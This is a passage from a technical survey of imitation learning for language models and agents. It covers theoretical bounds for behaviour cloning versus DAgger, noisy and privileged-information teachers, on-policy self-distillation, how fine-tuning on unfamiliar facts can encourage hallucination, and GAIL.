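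The horizon can still affect the bounds through the size of $\Pi$. If the student has a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is a sum of $H$ terms. DAgger can then do better than cloning, because its bound replaces $R$ with $u$, the most reward that one mistake can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards. But a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, as do nearly all students in practical work on imitation.

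Foster and colleagues also proved that no algorithm, with or without a live teacher, can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times $H/n$ on every problem, even when $u = 1$. For example, suppose one run in $n$ starts in an unusual state and stays there for all $H$ steps. There is a fair chance that none of the $n$ training runs starts in that state, and a student that then guesses the wrong action loses $H$ whenever it starts there. A live teacher doesn't help in this case, because the student never reaches the state during training and so can't ask what to do there.

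This is a worst-case result, so interaction can still help on particular problems. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the right second action is easy to learn whatever the first action was. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, while a DAgger student can ignore it and learn only the right second action. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived.

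Language models usually sample their answers, so they aren't deterministic teachers. With a teacher that samples, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The horizon still has no separate effect when $R$ is fixed, and interaction still brings no improvement that holds for every policy class.

### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

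To test the prediction, Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider. The teachers were networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each student had its teacher's architecture, which guarantees realizability. They scaled the rewards to make different horizons comparable. The student's shortfall hardly depended on the horizon in Walker2d. In BeamRider it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because a longer rollout contains more examples.

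The result was different when a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, longer sequences led to more failures. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's policy becoming more complex, and the size of the teacher's weights did grow with the length. This is consistent with the theorem, but it means performance can still fall with length when longer tasks are also harder, as they usually are in programming. None of these tests compared cloning with DAgger.

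The theorem is also hard to apply directly to a large model. For a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a training set of a million examples. Fine-tuning from a good starting point presumably needs far less data than the bound implies.

Imperfect training is a more serious problem. It adds a term proportional to $R\,\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ to the bound, where $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the student's excess log-loss over a whole rollout. For a fixed excess loss per token, this term grows with the length of the rollout, so the bound depends on the horizon again. If the loss is 0.0001 per token above the best achievable value, the excess over a 10,000-token solution is 1, and the bound allows complete failure.

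### Counting labels instead of rollouts

Foster and colleagues measured cost by the number of rollouts, so a DAgger run with labels at all $H$ steps counted the same as one demonstration. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled states instead. They kept the assumptions of a deterministic teacher and realizability, and analysed a variant of DAgger called Stagger:

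1. Run the current student.
2. Pick one state at random from the run.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do there.
4. Update the student on that answer and repeat.

After $N$ labels, the gap is at most about $uH\log|\Pi|/N$, ignoring the $\delta$ term. The same number of labels would make up only $N/H$ full demonstrations, for which the cloning bound is of order $RH\log|\Pi|/N$. So if an interactive label costs $C$ times as much as one in a demonstration, Stagger has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/u$.

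The proof treats learning as a game in which the student predicts the teacher's label in each of $N$ rounds. The student's total log-loss is at most about $\log|\Pi|$, because one policy in $\Pi$ predicts every label perfectly. The average error in the states the student reaches is thus at most about $\log|\Pi|/N$, and the 2011 argument multiplies this by $uH$. The result is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, because Stagger still needs about as many rollouts as before. The teacher labels one state in each rollout instead of $H$, and this accounting ignores the effort of running the student.

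Labelling a single state is relatively expensive with a language model. In the 40-turn bug fix priced earlier, the teacher would read an average of 30,750 tokens to label one random turn. With Claude Fable 5.2 that label costs about 27 cents, compared with 4 cents per turn when the teacher labels the whole run and caching covers the repeated text, so $C$ is about 6.5. If a successful fix earns a reward of 1, Stagger has the better guarantee only when one wrong turn lowers the teacher's chance of finishing by less than about 15 percentage points. Labelling every turn brings $C$ back to about 1 but gives up the proven advantage, which comes from spreading the labels over many runs.

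In simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps, Stagger matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, although the gains were small on the easier ones. Li and Zhang also proved that combining the two methods can beat either one alone. In their example, a driver follows a cliff road where any mistake is fatal, and occasionally moves onto a safe slope where a mistake leads to a rest area. The teacher never visits the rest area, so a cloned student there hasn't learned how to leave. A student trained only with Stagger keeps driving off the cliff before it can learn much else. A student that first clones the cliff driving needs only a few queries to learn the way out of the rest area. This supports the common practice of cloning before using an interactive method.

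### When the student can't represent the teacher

Realizability is doubtful when a model with 4 billion parameters imitates one with 120 billion. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what cloning does when no available student matches the teacher exactly. They measured the difference between two models by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole texts. This is zero for identical distributions and, unlike KL divergence, never becomes infinite. They looked for guarantees of the form

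$$D^2(\text{student}, \text{teacher}) \le C_{\text{apx}} \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \text{teacher}) + \text{(an error that vanishes with more data)}$$

The factor $C_{\text{apx}}$ measures how much worse the chosen student may be than the best one available. For cloning with the log-loss, it grows in proportion to $H$, even with unlimited data. It also grows with the logarithm of $W$, the largest ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to an available student's, so it is unbounded if $W$ is.

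An example shows why length matters. Suppose texts have 1,000 tokens. Student A copies the teacher almost perfectly on 999 texts out of 1,000, but on the remaining one, the teacher gives each token about 2.7 times the probability that A does. This adds 1 unit of log-loss per token, or 1,000 for that text, for an average of 1 per text. Student B is slightly wrong everywhere and loses 0.0009 per token, or 0.9 per text. Cloning selects B because its average loss is lower, although A would almost always behave like the teacher. With texts of 10 tokens, cloning would still select B, but B's loss of 0.009 per text would do little harm.

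The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that an existing statistical method, the $\rho$-estimator, keeps $C_{\text{apx}}$ constant by comparing pairs of students on whole texts and limiting how much any one text can count. But it requires solving a nested optimisation problem, which is impractical for large models. They also proved that, for a simplified class of language models, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor dramatically, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard.

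They then proved that no method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each token can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than $H$. This holds even if the learner can inspect the teacher's policy directly, because it must fix its own policy for each step before observing what the teacher does at later steps, so it can't determine which compromise will matter. The result also covers some interactive methods, including Forward, an early relative of DAgger that trains one policy per step.

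This barrier has two limitations. The proof uses students with separate parameters for each step, whereas transformers share parameters across steps. Also, the best student in its example is only $2^{-H}$ away from the teacher, so multiplying that distance by $H$ does no practical harm.

Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive algorithms can avoid the barrier. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes one candidate, a 2025 algorithm called GUITAR. GUITAR measures the student's limitations by their effect on the value of actions instead of by the distance between distributions. A student that can't reproduce the teacher's phrasing might still make all the decisions that affect the reward. However, GUITAR needs an extra structural assumption and has to start runs from states the teacher visits.

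### When the teacher slips

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, kept realizability and gave up the assumption that the teacher is worth copying exactly. Their teacher follows a good policy $\pi^*$ most of the time, but at each step it acts from an error distribution $\nu$ with probability $\eta$:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

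The student sees only the answers of $\pi^*_\eta$ but has to match the error-free $\pi^*$. Both the data and the goal differ from those of Foster and colleagues, who asked only that the student do as well as the teacher it observed.

Even if the student knows $\eta$ and $\nu$, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $H = 1{,}000$,

$$0.99^{-1000} \approx 23{,}000$$

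In the worst case, the student has to learn what to do in a late state that the teacher reaches only if it has made no errors. One rollout in 23,000 gets that far. The rate is one in 2.7 for 100 steps and less than one in 500 million for 2,000 steps.

With a live teacher, the student chooses the actions, so the teacher's errors never change the course of the run. Once the student has learned the earlier steps, it can reach the late state every time, and the teacher's answer there is right at least 99% of the time. The proof bounds the student's distance from $\pi^*$ by its disagreement with the noisy teacher in the states the student reaches, multiplied by a factor of order $(1-\eta)^{-2}$. At an error rate of $\eta = 1\%$, $(1-\eta)^{-2}$ is about 1.02.

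To find such a student, Sriraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning):

1. Give every policy in $\Pi$ the same weight.
2. Run the weighted mixture of policies and ask the noisy teacher for an action at each state.
3. Raise the weight of each policy according to how well it, with the known noise added, would have predicted those answers.
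4. After $n$ rounds, return the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

For a target distance $\varepsilon$, NAIL needs a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

At $H = 1{,}000$, NAIL's bound has a factor of 1 million. The offline bound's factor of 23,000 is smaller, but it applies only when the errors satisfy an extra condition, which always holds for a deterministic $\pi^*$. Without that condition, the offline factor is about 2.3 million, so the difference at 1,000 steps is small. At 2,000 steps, the offline factor is about 54 billion and NAIL's is 4 million.

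The separation is much clearer when $\pi^*$ is deterministic. A second algorithm, NAILGUN, then has no factor of $H$ in its bound and doesn't have to know $\eta$ or $\nu$. It requires $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$, where $\rho$ is the largest share of the errors that can fall on any one action. A teacher that always makes the same mistake must therefore be right more than half the time. But if no action receives more than a tenth of the errors, the teacher can be right as little as about 9% of the time, because the correct action is still its most common answer.

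### Two tests of the proposed loss

Neither algorithm can keep a weight for every possible setting of a neural network, so the experiments used a loss that the theory suggests. The student writes its text greedily, always choosing its most likely token. At each position the noisy teacher supplies a token $\tilde y_t$, and the student minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

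where $y$ is the student's own greedy text. This is close to DAgger without the stored dataset. A second version uses reverse KL on the same greedy text. Ordinary on-policy distillation samples the student's text instead, so an unlucky draw can lead to a state the student would not reach in use.

In the first experiment, small transformers added 31 digits modulo 7 and wrote out each running total. In the noisy condition, the teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total everything it wrote was random. Only about 3 in 1,000 demonstrations had no errors. Models trained with either version of the new loss reached perfect accuracy, while those trained with cloning or ordinary on-policy distillation still failed after 3 million examples. Without noise, cloning learned fastest, as expected from the theory of Foster and colleagues.

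This task strongly favours greedy text over sampled text. When the student's own running total was wrong, the teacher answered at random from then on, even in the noise-free condition. One badly sampled digit could therefore ruin the rest of the lesson, whereas a real teacher can often recover from a mistake.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. The teacher solved 59.9% of the problems at its normal temperature of 1 and none at a temperature of 4, which was the noisy condition. The student initially solved 9.1%.

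With the normal teacher, every online method clearly beat cloning, and the two that used forward KL reached about 40%. Greedy text made little difference with this teacher. With the noisy teacher, cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score. Both versions of the new loss raised it, so a student can learn something from a teacher that never completes a correct solution.

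But noise from high temperature is unusually easy to correct by asking again, because it flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the best token remains the most likely one. A teacher that misinterprets a problem, however, may repeat the same wrong step every time, and asking again won't reveal the error.

### Matching the proofs to the practice

The coding agents trained by turn-by-turn mixing were much smaller than their teacher, so realizability probably failed. Li and Zhang's result doesn't explain the agents' gains, because the teacher labelled every turn. The noise model also fits poorly, because the teacher failed most of its training tasks. This suggests that it often couldn't fix the bug, rather than that it could but made occasional mistakes.

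The noise model suits a different case, in which a developer improves a model by reinforcement learning and then uses it to teach a copy of the original model. The student has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle match it, but the teacher still samples some bad tokens in a long solution. The evidence is mixed even in this case. If the teacher's random errors were the main weakness of cloning, the Alibaba group's students should have learned more from predictable demonstrations than from varied ones, but they learned less. Sriraman and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect in modular addition, where a little noise sometimes helped cloning.

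None of the proofs explains why a moderate amount of interaction works best. They assume that a noisy teacher is as reliable in the student's states as in its own, but a real teacher becomes less useful as the student's failed reasoning gets longer. A theory of that decline might predict how long the student should act before the teacher takes over, which developers now decide by trial and error.

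It is also unclear how much of the gain in any one experiment comes from the student's limited capacity and how much from the teacher's errors. The GSM8K test varied the noise but used the same small student throughout. Repeating it with a student as large as the teacher would help separate the two explanations.

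## Teachers that know more than the student can see

The proofs above allow for a teacher that makes mistakes or is hard to imitate, but they assume that the teacher and the student see the same state. Developers often break this assumption on purpose, because a teacher gives better labels with *privileged information*, meaning information that the student won't have once deployed. For example, the planner that taught Mario could read the game's internal state, and a language model that corrects a student's mathematics may have the solution in its prompt.

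### Learning by cheating

In *Learning by Cheating* (which shares its title with Bagnell's slides), Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used this method to train a simulated car to drive through a town. They first trained a teacher that sees a map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around it. The student sees only the picture from a forward-facing camera and learns to choose the same path as the teacher. The table gives the student's success rate on routes in a new town and in new weather.

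| How the camera student learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| By cloning the simulator's autopilot directly | 20% |
| From the map teacher, in states the autopilot visited | 16% |
| From the map teacher, in the student's own states | 64% |
| As in the second row, with a label for every possible command | 96% |
| In its own states, with a label for every possible command | 100% |

Better information did not help by itself, as the second row shows. The gains came from querying the teacher more thoroughly. It could label any state the student reached, and in each state it could give the right path for all four commands ("turn left", "turn right", "go straight" and "follow the lane"), not just the active one.

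Giving the teacher the map works here because the student's camera shows most of what is on it. When the teacher stops at a red light, the student can see the light. But if the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, the student sees only the van and may learn to brake for some parked vans.

### Opening a door at random

Suppose a prize is behind one of two closed doors, with equal probability. The teacher can see through the doors and always opens the right one. The student sees the same two closed doors every time, and in half of the demonstrations the teacher opens the left one. If the student opens the left door with probability $q$, its average log-loss is

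$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log q - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$. More demonstrations only bring the student closer to a coin toss.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general rule. If $o$ is what the student observes and $s$ is the full state, the best imitator follows

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^*(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big]$$

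It averages the teacher's behaviour over all the states that look the same to the student.

With two doors, nobody could do better without seeing through them, but Weihs and colleagues show that averaging can be much worse than necessary when there is a safe option. In their version with four doors, the first door is the safe one, which needs a code and gives a reward of 1. One of the other three gives 2, and the remaining two give $-2$ each. The teacher knows where the 2 is and always picks that door, so its imitator picks one of those three doors at random and averages $(2-2-2)/3$, or about $-0.67$. A student that learned the code by trial and error would get 1, but the teacher never demonstrates the safe door because it never needs it.

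A privileged teacher doesn't demonstrate how to search, either. In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor, and the student starts in the middle and can see only one square ahead. If each end is 10 squares away, a sensible student would walk in one direction until it could see the end, then turn back if the goal wasn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. But the teacher knows where the goal is, so the label is "left" half the time and "right" the other half. A student trained on these labels moves at random until it can see an end, which takes 81 steps on average, and then needs about 10 more. Labelling the student's own states doesn't help, because the labels still depend on something the student can't see.

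Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains a second copy of the student only to imitate the teacher. When this copy can predict the teacher's action, the real student imitates the teacher too. Otherwise, it relies mostly on reinforcement learning.

The student's choice of door is random, but it may act afterwards as if it had known. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse a model that has learned to predict the whole record of such a game, including what is behind the door. In every demonstration the teacher finds the prize, so the model learns that an opened door has a prize behind it. When the model itself opens the left door at random, it treats its own choice as evidence:

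$$P(\text{prize on left} \mid \text{left}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize on left} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{left})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The symbol "do" marks an action that the model chose without the teacher's knowledge. The second formula is correct, but a model that just continues the record uses the first. A language model is especially prone to this error because everything it writes becomes part of its input. If it guesses a name in one sentence, then in the next it may treat that name as something the teacher knew.

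Live teaching can fix part of this when the student can discover the hidden fact during the task. Suppose the student may try again after opening the wrong door. Its first guess is random whether it learns by cloning or by DAgger. A clone has no examples of what to do after a wrong guess, since the teacher never opened the wrong door. A DAgger student does open it during training, and the teacher then labels the other door as the correct next action. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, 2022) proves that on-policy imitation is better suited to such problems than cloning, which treats the student's own bad actions as though the teacher had taken them.

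### LEAP: hidden hints for a language-model teacher

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, applied privileged teaching to language-model agents with a method called LEAP. They used it because a teacher that can do a task may still be unable to help a student recover from a mistake, such as putting the wrong object in the microwave.

The student first clones ordinary demonstrations, then attempts the training tasks. For failed runs, the teacher, GPT-4o, receives the student's history and information about the task that is hidden from the student. The teacher writes better reasons and actions for the student's steps, under instructions not to reveal the hidden information. The student retrains on all the data so far, as in DAgger, and the cycle repeats.

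In ALFWorld's household tasks, the hidden information included the locations of objects and the best actions. In WebShop, an online shopping test, it included a product that met the customer's request. In InterCode, where the agent works with files through typed commands, it was the correct command.

| Benchmark | Student | After cloning | Best result with LEAP | GPT-4o without hidden information |
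|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (unfamiliar games, success) | Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop (score out of 100) | Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode (success) | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
| InterCode (success) | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The student clearly outperformed GPT-4o in ALFWorld, narrowly outperformed it in WebShop, and matched it in InterCode only when the student had 70 billion parameters. In these comparisons, GPT-4o worked without the hidden information that the teacher had when it wrote the corrections. Choudhury and Sodhi attribute most of the ALFWorld lead to better searching. GPT-4o relied on general knowledge of where objects are usually kept, while the student had learned where the game tends to put them.

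The student's success depended heavily on how much hidden information reached the teacher's corrections. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five prompts for the teacher, ranging from minimal to free use of the information, and trained a student for one round with each. The clone they started from had solved about 88 of the 134 ALFWorld games, or 66%. After training, success was 73.1% with the most cautious prompt, 91% with the middle one and 5.2% with the freest.

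In one example task involving a kettle, the middle teacher sends the student to the stove because kettles are often on stove burners, a reason the student can use in any kitchen. The freest teacher chooses the same correct action but cites the hidden location as its reason. A student that imitates this reasoning learns to state a location it cannot know and then go there.

Their theorem expresses the trade-off. With $T$ steps and $u$ again measuring how much a mistake can cost, at least one student from $N$ rounds satisfies

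$$\frac{J(\text{student})}{T} \ge \frac{J(\text{teacher})}{T} - u\,\big(\epsilon + \gamma_N\big)$$

Here $J$ is total reward, $\gamma_N$ is the average regret of the training procedure, and $\epsilon$ is the distance between the teacher's actions and those of the best policy that sees only the student's history. Giving the teacher more information raises the first term but can also raise $\epsilon$. Further rounds of training shrink $\gamma_N$ but not $\epsilon$, so more queries to the teacher can't close this gap.

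Choudhury and Sodhi also replaced GPT-4o with the student model, which received the hidden information when acting as the teacher. Success in ALFWorld rose from 65.7% to 82.1% and then 91.8%, as high as with GPT-4o. They warn that other tasks may need a stronger model to use the information.

### A model that teaches itself

In 2026 this idea became popular under the name *on-policy self-distillation*. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied it to problems with known solutions. The student writes an answer, then a copy of the same model that has the reference solution in its prompt scores each token, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) attributes the method's popularity partly to the developer not needing a second model.

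Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use it to get more out of failed attempts. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Their method, SDPO, shows the model some feedback $f$ and recomputes the probabilities of the attempt it has already written. The advantage of each token is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

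The feedback may be an error message from a failed program or a successful attempt by the same model. In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Most tokens then score close to zero, and the tokens that make the mistake get negative scores.

On competitive programming problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool use, where it had no error messages, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Those averages cover two models on five subjects each, and one of the ten combinations, OLMo on chemistry, accounts for about 70% of the gain. Across the other nine, SDPO led by about 1 point on average, and GRPO scored higher in three. SDPO's answers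 were also up to 11 times shorter, which Hübotter and colleagues present as evidence that good reasoning needn't be long.

In July 2026, Kaur, Ri and colleagues, in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that shorter reasoning could come with lower accuracy. They trained five models that reason at length before answering, using 15,000 problems with full solutions for the teacher copy to read. They gave each trained model 16 attempts at 90 competition problems, with up to 38,912 tokens per attempt. Average accuracy fell in all five. The largest fall was from 37.2% to 30.8% (17% in relative terms), and the smallest was from 61.2% to 60.4%.

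Kaur and colleagues then varied the teacher for the model that had lost the most, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |
| A copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8% |

The middle rows are the most informative because the same larger model helped when it was given only the problem and did harm when it was also given the solution. Training used answers of at most 4,096 tokens in every case, so that limit alone can't explain the difference. The students stayed closer to their original long-run performance when the teacher's prompt included only the final answer than when it included a full solution.

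The harm appeared only when the models were allowed long answers. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per attempt, the self-distilled students did as well as the original models or better. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the original models usually matched or beat the students, whose answers were about a fifth shorter.

### Why a teacher with the answer discourages doubt

Kaur and colleagues propose an explanation that resembles the corridor example. A model without the solution has to search, and at some points it needs to stop, express uncertainty and try something else. A copy that is given the solution doesn't need to do this, so it assigns a low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to skip these steps too, even though it doesn't have the solution.

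They scored the same text with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. In one answer that was heading for a wrong result, the student wrote "But wait", and the informed teacher gave these two words scores of $-1.96$ and $-4.97$. The second score means that the teacher gave "wait" a probability about 144 times lower than the student did. In another answer, which ended correctly, a "but" that began a self-correction scored $-12.70$. Training with the informed Qwen3-8B teacher cut the student's use of "wait" from 3.85 to 2.54 per 1,000 tokens, while training with the uninformed teacher left it at 3.79.

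Kaur and colleagues also counted *forks*, which they define as positions where the most likely next token has a probability below 0.25. For a reasoning model, adding the full solution to the teacher's prompt cut the median share of positions that were forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. For a model trained to follow instructions without long reasoning, the share stayed near 6%. This could explain why self-distillation had helped such models more reliably.

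They do not claim to have shown that the loss of forks caused the loss of accuracy, and some of their results give reason for caution. Across all five self-distilled models, words that signal backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, though words that signal checking fell by 17%. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) independently trace such failures to a loss of expressed uncertainty. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support through an intervention that altered the teacher's internal activations so that it favoured reconsideration and stopped referring to the solution. Students trained by this teacher reconsidered as often as the original model and were more accurate than those trained by ordinary self-distillation.

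The kind of information the teacher sees seems to matter more than whether a model teaches itself. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, proposes that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. An error message presupposes little, which may be one reason SDPO did well on programming. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results on ten models, and these results agree with those of Kaur and colleagues. When the teacher saw a full chain of reasoning as well as the solution, its scores initially differed more from the student's than when it saw the solution alone, but the trained student was less accurate.

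It is also uncertain how much of the benefit, if any, comes from the teacher's extra information. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the solution with a worked example of a different problem, and the gains remained competitive.

### Facts the student doesn't know

Chen, Liu and colleagues found that self-distilled students also justified steps by citing a reference solution that was not in their prompt. The students invented the reference because they had learned to imitate a teacher that was given one. Ordinary factual hallucination can arise in the same way when the teacher's extra knowledge is in its memory instead of its prompt.

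John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk on truthfulness. According to The Decoder, he distinguished cases where a model guesses wrong from those where it completes a pattern, for example by failing to express uncertainty or by continuing an earlier mistake. Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) details the argument. Suppose a demonstration gives "Dodoma" as Tanzania's capital. If that fact is already stored in the student model, the student learns to report facts it has stored. If it isn't, the student may memorise this one answer, which does little harm, or it may learn more generally to answer such questions with a plausible name.

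The post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* connects this to averaging over hidden information. If $h$ is what the teacher knows and the student doesn't, the student's probability of writing $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing $h$ and then writing as confidently as someone who knew it. The student's probabilities can correctly reflect its uncertainty, for example 50% on "Dodoma" and 50% on "Dar es Salaam". But any single answer it writes states one city as fact, and the reader sees only that answer.

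Goldberg expects a student that clones a GPT model to guess confidently, as Gudibande and colleagues warned, and also to withhold some answers it knows because the teacher declined to give them. He recommends reinforcement learning because it can penalise wrong guesses. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. Without the penalty, a wrong answer would score the same as "I don't know", and the reward would still favour guessing.

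Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning changes the whole network, so the student might learn the missing facts. The other was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, models trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than models further trained with reinforcement learning, although one reader replied that this was true only of the largest model.

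Gekhman, Yona and colleagues addressed the first objection in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of training answers that it hadn't known beforehand. The model learned the new facts, but more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it made more errors on other questions, and the effect grew with the share of new facts. Stopping training early avoided much of the increase in errors.

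Kang and colleagues (*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, 2024) tested Schulman's mechanism more directly by changing the answers attached to unfamiliar training questions. When a fine-tuned model was later asked a question it couldn't answer, its response resembled those training answers. A model trained on specific answers guessed a specific answer, while one trained on "I don't know" tended to say that.

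Later work suggests that a habit of guessing is only part of the problem. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025) that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A student that has just learned about Dodoma might then name it when asked about another country. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) formulates a law of forgetting that points to similar damage. Relabelling unfamiliar questions would reduce the guessing, but any new facts left in the data could still damage what the student already knew.

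Relabelling is now practical. Goldberg's difficulty was that nobody knows which facts a model has, but a developer can ask the student each question several times before training and replace the teacher's answer with "I don't know" where the student keeps failing. Relabelling is still needed when the teacher scores the student's own text. Suppose the student writes "I'm not sure" with a probability of 0.3, and a teacher that knows the capital gives those words a probability of 0.001. Their score is $\log(0.001/0.3)$, or about $-5.7$, so training pushes the student towards naming a city.

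## Inferring a reward from demonstrations: inverse and adversarial methods

Goldberg proposed discouraging confident guessing with a reward that penalises wrong answers, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to find a reward under which the teacher's behaviour is the best available, then trains the student to maximise that reward. Like cloning, it needs only a fixed set of demonstrations, but the student usually learns from its own attempts.

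### From behaviour to a reward

An algorithm can compare the student's driving with the teacher's to set the weights that Abbeel and Ng didn't trust themselves to choose. Suppose the student follows the car ahead too closely 10% of the time and the teacher 1%. The algorithm raises the penalty for tailgating, retrains the student and compares the two again. If the student now changes lanes less often than the teacher, the algorithm lowers the penalty for changing lanes. It repeats this process until the student's averages match the teacher's.

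Many costs can explain the same behaviour. If nothing costs anything, every way of driving is optimal, including the teacher's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) starts from a standard formula that rules this case out:

$$\max_{c}\Big(\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s,a)] - H(\pi)\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[c(s,a)]$$

Here $c$ is the cost, or the negative of the reward, and $H$ is the policy's entropy, which is larger when its choices are more varied. With zero cost, the best policy under this formula acts at random, unlike the teacher. The inner minimum finds the best student for the current cost, and the outer maximum adjusts the cost so that the teacher outperforms that student by as much as possible. Early methods were slow because every change to the cost required another run of reinforcement learning.

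### GAIL: a classifier as the reward

Ho and Ermon proved that if the cost can be any function at all, this procedure produces a student that visits each pair of state and action as often as the teacher does. Their algorithm, GAIL, aims for that match directly. An exact match to a finite set of recordings would force the student to avoid every state the recordings happened to miss, so GAIL uses a classifier to measure the mismatch more smoothly:

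$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

$D(s,a)$ is the classifier's estimated probability that a pair came from the student, and $\lambda$ weights the entropy. One round works as follows.

1. The student carries out a batch of rollouts.
2. The classifier takes a training step towards telling the student's pairs from the teacher's recorded ones.
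3. Each step in the student's rollouts gets the cost $\log D(s,a)$, and the student takes a small reinforcement learning step to lower its total cost from there on.

The student gets a reward of about −0.1 for a pair that the classifier rates at 0.9 and −2.3 for one it rates at 0.1, so it increases its reward by imitating the teacher more closely. Once the student matches the teacher, the best the classifier can do is rate every pair at 0.5.

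This gives the student a reward signal in states the teacher never visited. If Pomerleau's van drifts left, the classifier labels the unusual view as the student's, so the steering that led there gets a lower reward and steering back gets a higher one. But the student has to discover the correction by trial and error.

The table shows average scores on three simulated control tasks. Each demonstration has about 50 steps.

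| Task and number of demonstrations | Teacher | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid, 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher, 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |

GAIL made far better use of the demonstrations on the harder tasks, although cloning did better on Reacher, a simple arm. But GAIL needed a lot of experience. On Humanoid, its student took 75 million steps, while the teacher's demonstrations contained at most 12,000. Ho and Ermon say GAIL used about as much experience as reinforcement learning had needed to train the teachers. They also point out that DAgger can query the teacher for the action that GAIL has to find by exploring.

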